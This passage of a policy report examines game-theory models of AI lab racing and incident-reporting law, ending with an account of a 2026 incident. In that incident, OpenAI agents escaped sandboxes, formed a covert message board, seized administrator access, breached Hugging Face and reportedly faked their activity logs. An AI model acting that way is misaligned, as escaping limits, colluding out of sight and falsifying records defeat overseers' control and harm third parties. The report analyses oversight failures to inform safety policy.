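| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |

More enmity never makes the race safer. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, because the average gap between the best two shrinks. The exception is in the last two rows, where skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one, so the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

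The effect of information surprised Armstrong and colleagues. In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities, because they then have no particular reason to think that a small cut in safety would change the result. Once capabilities are public, a leader cuts its precautions when it sees that the runner-up is close behind, but it can also see when the runner-up is far behind. In the third row, a leader with an advantage of 0.5 or more takes full precautions, whereas a team that knows only its own capability never quite does. Publishing everyone's capability therefore lowers the risk in that row from 56% to 42%, though it raises the risk in the fourth row from 4.7% to 12%.

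All this depends on each team choosing its safety level once, with no chance to respond if a rival speeds up. Real labs can respond to some extent.

### A prize for one lab and a loss for all

In the model, a disaster is equally bad for every team, whichever one causes it. A shared hazard like this distorts a lab's decision even if the lab knows the risk exactly.

Suppose that one of three labs can earn an extra $10 billion by releasing a model a month early. The early release adds a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost each lab $400 billion and the rest of the world $20 trillion. The lab's own expected loss is 1% of $400 billion, or $4 billion, so it releases early. The three labs' combined expected loss is $12 billion, so as a group they would rather wait. Including the rest of the world, the expected loss is $212 billion. Economists call the part that falls on others an externality.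 A company also can't lose more than it owns, so beyond that point a worse disaster adds nothing to its private loss.

The lab's gain from an early release also overstates the gain to the industry. If $8 billion of the $10 billion comes from customers who would otherwise have paid the other two labs, the industry as a whole gains only $2 billion. In deciding when to release, the lab weighs the full $10 billion against only a small part of the harm.

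The example also shows that competition is only part of the problem. If the three labs merged, the new company would count the $12 billion and stop treating the $8 billion as a gain. It would still ignore the $200 billion that falls on people outside the industry, unless it had some other reason to count it, such as the law.

### Racing at a loss

One might expect a large enough shared disaster to make everyone stop. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. Two players, who could be countries or companies, race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Tan takes to mean AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks. The player that deploys first pays an investment I. With probability π the system is safe and worth V, and otherwise a disaster costs each player D. If the winner takes the whole prize, then

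leading is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I, and

following is worth −(1 − π)D.

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Leading is better than following whenever V is greater than I/π, however large D is.

Suppose an AI system requires an investment of $1 trillion, has an 80% chance of being safe, and would cost each player $20 trillion in a disaster. A player would rather lead than follow once the system is worth $1.25 trillion, but deployment has a positive expected value only above $6.25 trillion. Between these values, in what Tan calls the "suicide region", players deploy at an expected loss. At a value of $5 trillion, for example, the leader expects to lose $1 trillion and the follower $4 trillion, so each wants to lead. A worse disaster widens the region. If it would cost each player $100 trillion, the region stretches from $1.25 trillion to $26.25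 trillion.

Tan's result follows from comparing the leader with the follower when someone deploys either way, with equally good precautions, so both face the same disaster risk. The comparison leaves out the case where neither player deploys for another year and both use the time to make the system safer. Tan describes a race already under way, in which a player expects the rival to press on, and contrasts it with work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon on the choice before a race begins. They found that restraint by both sides can be stable if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first.

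Tan also considers a player that thinks itself safer than its rival. If it puts its own chance of deploying safely at 80% and its rival's at 70%, then going first lowers the chance of a $20 trillion loss by 10 percentage points. That reduction is worth $2 trillion, twice the investment, so the player would rather deploy a worthless system than let its rival go first. Here the size of the disaster does matter, and a larger one makes the race worse, because the player most worried about catastrophe has the strongest reason to hurry. The careful lab at the start of this section reasoned the same way.

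Tan proposes changing the payoffs. A penalty that falls only on the player that deploys an unsafe system doesn't cancel out, but it would have to be twice the cost of the disaster, or $40 trillion in the example, and Tan accepts that nobody could put up that much. Alternatively, the winner could share the prize. In the example, the follower would have to receive about 44% of it for the players to wait as long as their joint interest requires.

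*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also shows firms racing at a loss, but only when there are enough of them. In its model, each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down. If more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. The expected value of achieving AGI turns negative above a critical number of firms, but they still race. Dziuda told her policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would affect the firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

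In the model, giving each firm more money or computing power always brings AGI closer, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical number of firms. When there are few firms, according to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety because a firm can move fast and still take precautions. Limiting computing power could therefore do harm in a small industry. The researchers suggest combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

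### What turns a race into a cooperation problem

Rivals may fail to agree to go slowly even if they would all be better off doing so. In 2019, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that competition can lead companies to invest too little in responsible development, and that whether companies can cooperate depends on their payoffs and how far they trust one another. The table illustrates this with an invented example of two labs. It gives one lab's payoff, and the other lab faces the same choice.

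| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Lab is careful | 6 | 1 |
| Lab hurries | 8 | 3 |

Each lab gains 2 by hurrying, whatever its rival does, so both hurry and get 3, though both would get 6 if they were careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone can't solve it, because a lab that is certain its rival will be careful still prefers the 8 it gets by hurrying to the 6 it gets by being careful.

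Now suppose that customers punish a lab that cuts corners, so that hurrying against a careful rival brings only 5. A lab that expects its rival to be careful will now be careful too, since 6 is more than 5, but one that expects its rival to hurry will still hurry, since 3 is more than 1. If p is the probability that the rival is careful, being careful is the better choice when 6p + 1(1 − p) is greater than 5p + 3(1 − p), that is, when p is above two thirds. The remaining problem is whether each lab is confident enough that the other will be careful.

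Askell, Brundage and Hadfield name five things that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to a number in the example. A lab is more likely to cooperate if it has more confidence in its rival (a higher p), gains more when both are careful (the 6), loses less when it alone is careful (the 1), gains less by exploiting a careful rival (the 8), or suffers more when both hurry (the 3). In the version with the punished lab, raising the 1 to 2 lowers the confidence a lab needs in its rival from two thirds to one half.

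Researchers disagree about which version describes AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description because racing isn't in a player's own interest. It argues that advocates of racing may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that both versions can arise in a single model, depending on how dangerous AI is. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a full stop to maximum speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed fraction g of the maximum speed. There is no risk while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and the risk rises or stays level as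 the gap grows. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

The result depends on two cutoffs, which the firms compare with the effective hazard. The effective hazard is the constant rate of disaster that would reduce the value of racing by as much as the changing risk the firms actually face. The first cutoff, (1 − g)(α − β), is the profit growth each firm gives up if both slow to the pace of the threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. The second, (1 − g)α, is what a firm gives up if it slows while its rival keeps racing. It is larger because the rival's progress still hurts the firm that slowed. With α = 2, β = 1 and a threshold that rises at half the maximum speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

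| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing, but not racing everywhere |

At a hazard of 0.9, each of two tied firms earns 0.40 per unit of initial profit if both pace forever and about 0.34 if both race. Racing can still persist because of the same problem of confidence, here in a game that unfolds over time. Against a rival that never slows down, a slightly leading firm earns 0.3448 if it races throughout and 0.3396 if it paces until the rival catches up and then races again. The loss from pacing is only about 1.5%, but it is enough to keep the firm racing.

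In Fudenberg and Koh's model, unlike Tan's, greater danger favours restraint, because slowing down can make the world safer. The leading firm alone determines how far AI is above the threshold, so if it pauses, the danger falls at least until the other firm catches up. That firm also wants to survive and may then stop too. In Tan's race, a player that waits does not stop its rival from deploying. Labs that release new models every few months and can respond to one another seem closer to Fudenberg and Koh's firms, but Tan's assumption would be more realistic if one deployment would settle the race for good. Even in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader already far above the threshold keeps racing, because safety would take too long to catch up.

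Their model also reverses Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information. If a firm can hide new models until it deploys them, it can speed up in secret. With a six-month delay before discovery and the same threshold speed, it would gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival could respond. In the middle range of hazards, a long enough delay makes pacing impossible to sustain. Teams in the older model use information to judge whether a rival is close, while firms in the newer one can also use it to catch a rival that speeds up.

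### How much of the risk comes from the contest

None of these models shows how large the effect of rivalry might be. Gan (2026) tries to estimate it in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In Gan's model, three labs pass through a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms human experts in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power for research into more capable models. Slower research leaves more time for safety knowledge to build up, but also prolongs exposure to models that are already dangerous.

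Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the total hazard before a lab accepts it. Under a common rule set to maximise the three labs' joint profit, a reduction of 0.25% would be enough. A lab that chooses for itself counts only a third of the hazard that its own research adds, so it requires 0.75%. It also wants a better chance of winning the prize for the leading company, and a year's lead over two level rivals raises that chance from a third to 55%. Competing for the prize adds 7.5 percentage points, so a racing lab requires a reduction of about 8.3%, 33 times the reduction required under the common rule.

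| Arrangement | Computing power for research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| No contest, but each lab counts a third of its hazard | 0.33% | 12% |
| Contest, but each lab counts all of its hazard | 3.1% | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

The race lasts 18 months, while the common rule extends the period to 69 months. Competition and the hazard that labs don't count together account for the difference of 69 percentage points in the chance of catastrophe. Ending competition first lowers the risk by 63 points, or 91% of the difference. If the labs first start to count all their hazard, the risk falls from 75% to 33%, and ending competition afterwards removes another 27 points, or 39% of the difference. Competition's share averages 65% over the two orders. The order matters so much because the two factors multiply each other. A lab that counts a third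 of the harm needs only a third as much incentive to hurry.

The number of labs also strongly affects the risk. The chance of catastrophe would be 53% with two racing labs and 81% with four. If only one of three labs slowed to the pace of the common rule, its rivals would reduce their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the rule achieves when it binds every lab. UChicago Harris reports a more hopeful result from a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which rivals slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. The rivals in Gan's model also slow down, but not by nearly enough.

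Gan acknowledges that these figures are illustrations. The 75% chance of catastrophe and the 18 months are inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the chance of catastrophe is set at 25% instead, the difference between racing and the common rule shrinks to 21 points, and the contest's average share of that difference falls to 44%. If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no contest, however strong, can produce the assumed behaviour.

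A further problem is that Gan's method attributes to competition any haste that his other factors don't explain. He assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into research, finds that impatience and uncounted hazard can't explain so large a share, and sets the strength of the contest to account for the rest. If a lab races because its managers underestimate the danger, this method counts their mistake as competition.

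### Built-in assumptions about safety and labs

In all the formal models, caution reduces speed or profit, though the models represent this differently. *To regulate or not* (2019), another race model, assumes that safe development is slower and more expensive. Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from a team's score, and Tan equates safety research with waiting. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threshold rises at the same rate whatever the firms do, so a firm can gain safety only by waiting.

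Race models assume that safety work slows a lab down, and it often does. OpenAI said that its new controls after the July incident slowed its research. But some safety work also improves the product, and a lab would do it even during a race. For example, training models on people's judgements of their answers, a method that came partly from alignment research, helped make chatbots useful enough to sell. An accident can also delay a lab if it has to stop and repair its systems. Race models therefore apply best to precautions that bring no commercial benefit, such as a long final test that will probably find nothing. Working out how much of labs' safety work is of that kind would take evidence from actual labs.

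More safety work may also reduce the risk less than expected when labs are racing. In Gan's model, when every lab's share of computing power for safety rises from 5% to 25%, the racing labs respond by putting 75% into research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the chance would be 4%.

The models also treat each lab as a single player that knows the risk and carries out its own decisions. They leave out organisational failures, such as managers overruling a safety team or engineers learning to ignore an alarm, so they can't show that competition matters more than these failures. Real people in a race may not calculate the way the models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that fear of falling behind and early momentum also drove unsafe choices.

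Rivalry and misjudgment of the hazard within labs might combine. In the example from Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms that face a hazard of 1.2 would have good reason to pace themselves. But if several harmless releases led both firms' managers to believe the hazard was only 0.4, they would race and think it the only sensible choice, which it would be if the hazard really were that low.

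## The case that weak public oversight is the main source

Two firms that race because both underestimate a hazard can't easily correct each other, because each sees only its own near misses. American airlines had this problem in 1974. That autumn, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood a clearance and narrowly missed a mountain. They told their company, which warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

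United had encouraged its crews to report mistakes and had acted on the report, and TWA wasn't cutting corners to beat a rival. People who blame weak public oversight for most of the risk argue from cases like this one. They say that standards drift in every company and companies compete in every industry, so neither fact can explain why some hazardous industries are much safer than others. They think the difference is whether someone outside the companies can see what is going wrong, investigate it and compel a change. In 1976 NASA began collecting confidential reports of near misses from across American aviation. NASA runs the system instead of the aviation regulator because pilots would hesitate to confess to the body that can suspend their licences.

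Public oversight plausibly explains aviation's safety record, but this is hard to prove. Airlines also fly well-understood machines, cannot hide a crash, and lose passengers who are afraid, and these factors may explain the record too. There is no comparable group of unregulated airlines to test this against. The space shuttle also complicates the argument, because a presidential commission investigated the Challenger accident from outside, yet NASA still let safety slip gradually until it lost Columbia. Supporters of public oversight can reply that the commission disbanded and that no outside regulator had authority over shuttle launches afterwards.

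### What outsiders can see

Most of what the public knows about a frontier model comes from the lab that built it. California requires developers to publish a report on each model they release, but the law sets no particular standard for these reports, according to a California Assembly analysis. Developers need only explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, so they can comply with a thin report.

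The reports may also describe a safer setup than the one used inside the lab. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, who told reporters that labs run models internally without their safeguards and that published evaluations may not represent how a lab has used a model. Chan didn't tie this to a particular incident, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that safeguards were off during tests in which their models hacked other companies.

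The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, tries to make the labs' disclosures comparable. For the July edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The best grade for plans to prevent an existential catastrophe was a D+. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the findings as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a durable replacement.

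The index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, using evidence collected up to 3 June, about five weeks before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The reviewers had only public documents and a voluntary survey that four of the nine companies didn't answer, and they could not have known about the warning signs at OpenAI in late May. They did rightly advise the company to evaluate the risks of internal use before broad internal use began. The grades also depend slightly on how a company treats the institute itself, since the indicators include whether the company answered the survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute had organised.

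Listed companies must also tell investors about events that matter to their finances. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) measured how often AI incidents appear in companies' filings. They took 1,389 incidents dated from 2019 to 2026 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on media reports, and matched 307 of them to 21 companies listed in the United States. They then searched the company's filings from the 12 months after each incident. Only four of the 307 incidents appeared as specific events. In three more cases, the company mentioned a legal consequence without identifying the incident. General language about AI risk was common, but it matched both the technology and the harm involved in only 84 cases.

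This doesn't show that the companies broke the law, because the legal test is whether a reasonable investor would consider an incident important. The incidents that companies did report in their filings tended to be expensive or to have led to formal legal action. Zillow, for example, reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported one of about $478 million from its Cruise robotaxis. A company would have little reason to report a near miss that could have killed thousands of people but cost it nothing. The study also left out 243 incidents at private companies, a group that included OpenAI at the time. Rules on disclosure to investors were never meant to protect the public from accidents, so lawmakers have created separate duties to report accidents.

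### Who must report, and how fast

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for lab staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026). It is hard to tell which companies those are. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, reported outside estimates that only a few models had reached this threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. But Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee of the California Assembly, told a hearing in August 2026 that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds when the law passed. She added that it was unclear whether anyone was complying, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

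| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers above 10²⁶ operations | Developers of frontier models, from January 2027 | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| What triggers a report | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four kinds | Serious harm to people, rights, property, the environment or critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches |
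| How fast | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| What can follow | A civil penalty for failing to report | A civil penalty for failing to report | The European Commission can demand information, evaluate the model or order its withdrawal |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that New York has a single deadline for reporting incidents, while California and the EU vary theirs with severity. The EU deadlines come from a voluntary code of practice, which allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

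Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, find that the state laws require incident reports to include little more than the date of the event and a brief summary. Those details would not show how hard it had been for a model to escape, or whether the company had seen similar incidents before. The laws also don't require anyone to find out either of these things. The Commission has stronger powers but can decide whether to use them.

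### The Hugging Face intrusion as a test

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way. Since the intrusion caused no death, injury or mass damage, only the category for deceptive models could apply. Arnold and Llerena split that category into three conditions and found each one uncertain in this case.

OpenAI's agents had certainly got round their restrictions, but in July nobody outside the company knew whether they had used deception to do it. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception arguably didn't apply, since OpenAI had not planned for the agents to attack a real company. Arnold and Llerena thought the hardest condition to establish was a materially higher risk of catastrophe, because the damage was limited and far short of mass casualties.

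On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told the Assembly hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The state gave this view before some of the most relevant evidence was public. METR published its report on the agents' behaviour on 26 August. By Mission Local's account, it described agents faking parts of their own activity logs, which bears directly on whether they had deceived OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena object that the reporting rule is circular. Under these laws a lab has to report only if a model was deceptive and catastrophic risk has grown, but officials often need an investigation to tell whether either is true.

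State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. He told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Wiener was running for Congress at the time and had an incentive to think so, but SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits, which SB 53 does not. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, but since the hack they have called for a stronger SB 53.

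Europe's rules worked somewhat better. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. But the EU doesn't require an independent investigation of such an incident. It also doesn't require developers to share the lessons routinely with other labs, which is the kind of warning TWA's pilots lacked in 1974.

OpenAI limited METR and Redwood's investigation by subject as well as by date. Mission Local reports that the investigators agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards were, or how well it had investigated and repaired the failure. The investigators had unusual access to the agents' records, but they did not address the organisational questions that would help most in deciding whether the lab itself was to blame. California's attorney general has announced an investigation that could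 go further.

### Models that never leave the lab

Much of the law is written as if danger begins at release, so it is poorly suited to an unreleased prototype like the one in the July incident. California's rules on deceptive models and on summaries of internal risk do cover such models, but the summaries go to the state, not the public. The duties in the EU's AI Act apply to models that a company places on the market. The Act's preamble exempts a company's own model when it is used in purely internal processes, provided that these are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A research prototype might qualify for this exemption and lose it only when it attacked someone.

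Arnold and Llerena expect this gap to matter more over time. Labs are usually the first users of their own models, and if they use them to speed up their research, the difference between what insiders and outsiders know will grow. A badly designed reporting duty could widen this gap further. If the law makes a lab report whatever its risk assessments find but sets no minimum for those assessments, the lab can most easily avoid having anything to report by looking less carefully.

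### Investigators with no power to punish

American aviation has an investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), that is separate from its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. When an airliner crashes, the NTSB takes charge of the wreckage and the flight recorders. The manufacturer, the airline and the unions lend it technical staff, but the board keeps lawyers out of the team and writes the conclusions itself. Its independence allows it to name the regulator's mistakes among the causes. Courts cannot admit its reports as evidence in lawsuits over damages, so a company can help to explain a crash without the report being used against it in those lawsuits. Victims can still sue, but they have to prove their case with other evidence.

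The NTSB can investigate dangers and recommend changes, but it cannot compel anyone to act. For decades it urged airlines to install a system that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are. In January 2025 a passenger jet without one collided with an Army helicopter near Washington, and 67 people died. The Straits Times' *US Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* reports that lawmakers did not agree to require the system in civilian aircraft until November 2026, and that they had not yet settled the rules for military aircraft.

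The US government has some power to compel AI labs but very little ability to find out what happens inside them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department cited national security and used export controls to order the suspension of Anthropic's model Fable 5 within days of its release, as the Future of Life Institute recounts. Officials can use such an order to stop a model that already worries them, but not to learn what has been going wrong inside a lab. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would give a new regulator the power to have advanced models evaluated and to block dangerous ones. The strictest, the SAFE AI Act, would cover internal use as well as release, though most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

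Other bills would create an investigator roughly like the NTSB. Senator Ed Markey has proposed an independent five-member board with the power to subpoena evidence, a duty to publish its findings and an anonymous channel for reporting near misses. It would also examine failures by regulators, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. A rival House bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, would put its board inside the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, which the board might then have to judge. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that this board could neither enforce rules nor assign liability.

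Both bills take cyberattacks as their starting point, which suits the incidents of 2026. But if a model deceived its developers for months without breaking into anyone's computers, the deception could be a very serious near miss and still fall outside both boards' work.

The United States has tried a board of this kind for cybersecurity. In 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board reported on a Chinese intrusion into American officials' email, which Microsoft hosted, and judged the company's security culture inadequate. Outside investigators can evidently identify organisational causes when asked to. But the board had no subpoena power, and the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

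GovAI's brief recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, along with six measures that would give investigators evidence to examine. Two of these would extend reporting to near misses and to incidents in training, evaluation and internal use. With both in place, the Hugging Face intrusion would have been much easier to classify as reportable, without an argument about deception. The brief also recommends specifying which data the labs must preserve. Airliners carry flight recorders to preserve evidence for investigators, but an AI system, unlike an aircraft, might alter its own records.

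Another measure would make it easier to trace an agent to its developer. After Hugging Face announced the attack, the public did not learn whose agents were responsible until OpenAI came forward five days later. Developers would also have to plan repairs, someone would check that they made them, and the lessons would be shared with other labs.

GovAI's last suggestion is a trial of safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and candidly. A company that fears a lawsuit has good reason to report as little as possible. But if the protection is too generous, a negligent lab could avoid paying for the damage by reporting it. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* would therefore combine safe harbours with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. The SAFE AI Act would instead make developers liable for unintended actions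 that their models take against third parties.

AI probably needs both mandatory and voluntary incident reporting, because a mandatory system is unlikely to catch everything. The law can fairly easily enforce a duty to report a break-in, because the victim may notice it. But if only three engineers saw a model try to switch off its monitoring, the authorities would find out only if someone chose to tell them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and discusses both mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels.

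### Expertise, rigid rules and secrets

Many critics doubt that governments understand frontier AI well enough to oversee it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed federal framework under which the government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. The framework would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier model.

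Handling incident reports also takes staff. OpenAI and Anthropic are already investigating tens of thousands of incidents. An agency that received 20,000 reports a year and spent an hour on each would need about a dozen full-time people just to read them. AI tools might help, but according to Gioino, Chan called the tools that investigators used on the agents' records in the Hugging Face case "super, super unreliable".

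This objection is stronger against licensing than against investigation, because an official who approves a model has to predict what it will do, while an investigator can study an actual event and perhaps its logs. The NTSB gets help from the manufacturer's engineers, who know a new aircraft better than it does, and the airline and the unions, whose interests differ, can challenge what they say. This would be harder to copy for AI, because the only people who know an unreleased model well may all work for the lab under investigation. Experts from rival labs could challenge them, but the lab would then have to show its competitors some of its most valuable secrets.

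A law can also make a poor idea hard to change. The Carnegie Endowment noted in 2025 that California's computing threshold would not cover DeepSeek's latest models. Yet American government tests found those models far easier to hijack than comparable ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. Better training methods could bring more dangerous models below the threshold. The law requires a yearly review of the threshold from 2027, and Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have a narrow power to revise the reporting rules. Reporting duties should stay useful for longer than technical standards. If a 2024 law had prescribed how to isolate a model, it would probably have missed the ways agents got out in 2026, whereas a law that only required a report whenever a model got out would still have worked.

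Security is a harder problem. A full account of an escape helps other labs, but it also helps criminals and perhaps future models that train on public text. OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw. Publishing the details before the software's maker had fixed the flaw would have endangered the software's other users, but keeping quiet would have left them unable to protect themselves. Software companies usually tell the maker first and the public after the fix. That works less well for a weakness in a model's behaviour, which may have no quick fix.

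Confidential reports to a government avoid publication, but they also gather every lab's weaknesses in one place, which makes them a target for foreign intelligence services. A small state office may not be able to protect them. Strict secrecy can also keep the federal government from ever learning of a threat to national security, even though it is often better equipped to act on one. For this reason, Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that limit what officials may pass on about models in internal use.

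## Which layer failed in the incidents of 2026

In late August 2026 OpenAI published a timeline of what its staff saw and decided before and after the Hugging Face intrusion, and METR and Redwood published their findings from the agents' records. By then Anthropic, Meta and a British government institute had also disclosed that models had attacked outsiders during tests, and Google did so later. These cases allow a first check on whether accidents come mainly from the labs' own organisation, the rivalry between them or failures of outside oversight.

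The sequence of decisions below is OpenAI's own account, which nobody has checked as closely as METR checked the agents' behaviour.

### OpenAI's decisions before the intrusion

OpenAI's agents worked in sandboxes, computing environments designed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. They could fetch software packages from a shared internal service, and many of them used the same login for it. On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, and it left a note on this service asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents soon found such notes and added their own, which turned the service into a message board. Flaws in the same service eventually gave the agents a way to reach the internet.

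One team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access around 26 May, according to OpenAI. The company doesn't say whom the team told.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about scanning on the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and saw that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. Agents had taken administrator rights over the package service the day before, but staff discovered this only after the agents' traffic crashed the service on 4 July.

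On 5 July responders found the takeover, shut the service down and cancelled the agents' credentials. Over two days they blocked the routes the agents had used, reported a flaw to the software's maker and started a clean copy of the service. Responders had identified the message board eight days earlier, but the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents still didn't know about it or understand how much the agents' communication mattered. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

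METR reports that the new runs involved at least tens of thousands of agents, many of which worked for several days. The earliest run in METR's records began at about 9 p.m. UTC that evening. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents were back on the internet at six minutes past midnight and had a new message board by the end of the next day.

OpenAI had repaired the flaws it knew about and then set agents to work on the same test with a service of the same design. Repairing only the known flaws was inadequate because agents with tasks they couldn't solve looked for new ones. A leader who knew about the message board might still have restarted the tests, but would have understood that one agent's discovery could reach hundreds of others.

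The advice of 27 June looks like an individual's mistake, but the on-call staff may have had little to guide them. OpenAI has since begun to define which kinds of agent behaviour require escalation and who has the authority to stop a run. It also accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

### The intrusion and the missing monitor

The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. Agents first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server on the afternoon of the 11th, and in under 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several of the company's clusters. Chance may have limited the damage, because many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at once at about 1:30 a.m. on the 12th. METR thinks some outside process probably killed them, and doesn't know what they would have achieved otherwise.

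Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on the 13th and announced the attack on the 16th. On the 17th, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its research systems. Responders did not connect it to Hugging Face until the next day, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials in its clean-up. OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it had ended, as Forlini (2026) stresses in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI might have taken even longer to find out if agents hadn't attacked its systems too.

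OpenAI already had software for monitoring models' chains of thought for signs of trouble, but the company used it mainly on agents that helped staff write code, and not on these research runs. The filters that block dangerous hacking in OpenAI's products were also off.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but METR's investigation did not cover this. OpenAI expanded the monitoring after studying the incident, so detecting that same incident is an easy test. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. On 27 June, staff had an alert and understood a good part of what was happening, but they let the run continue.

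A new rule may therefore matter more than the new software. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. Under that rule, the staff who responded on 27 June would probably have had to pause the run, since the activity they found was real.

### What the agents were trying to achieve

In each ExploitGym task, a model must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, called a flag. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs are impossible to break into that way. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI could have removed them, but evaluators have a reason to keep the hardest tasks, which show when a model has improved.

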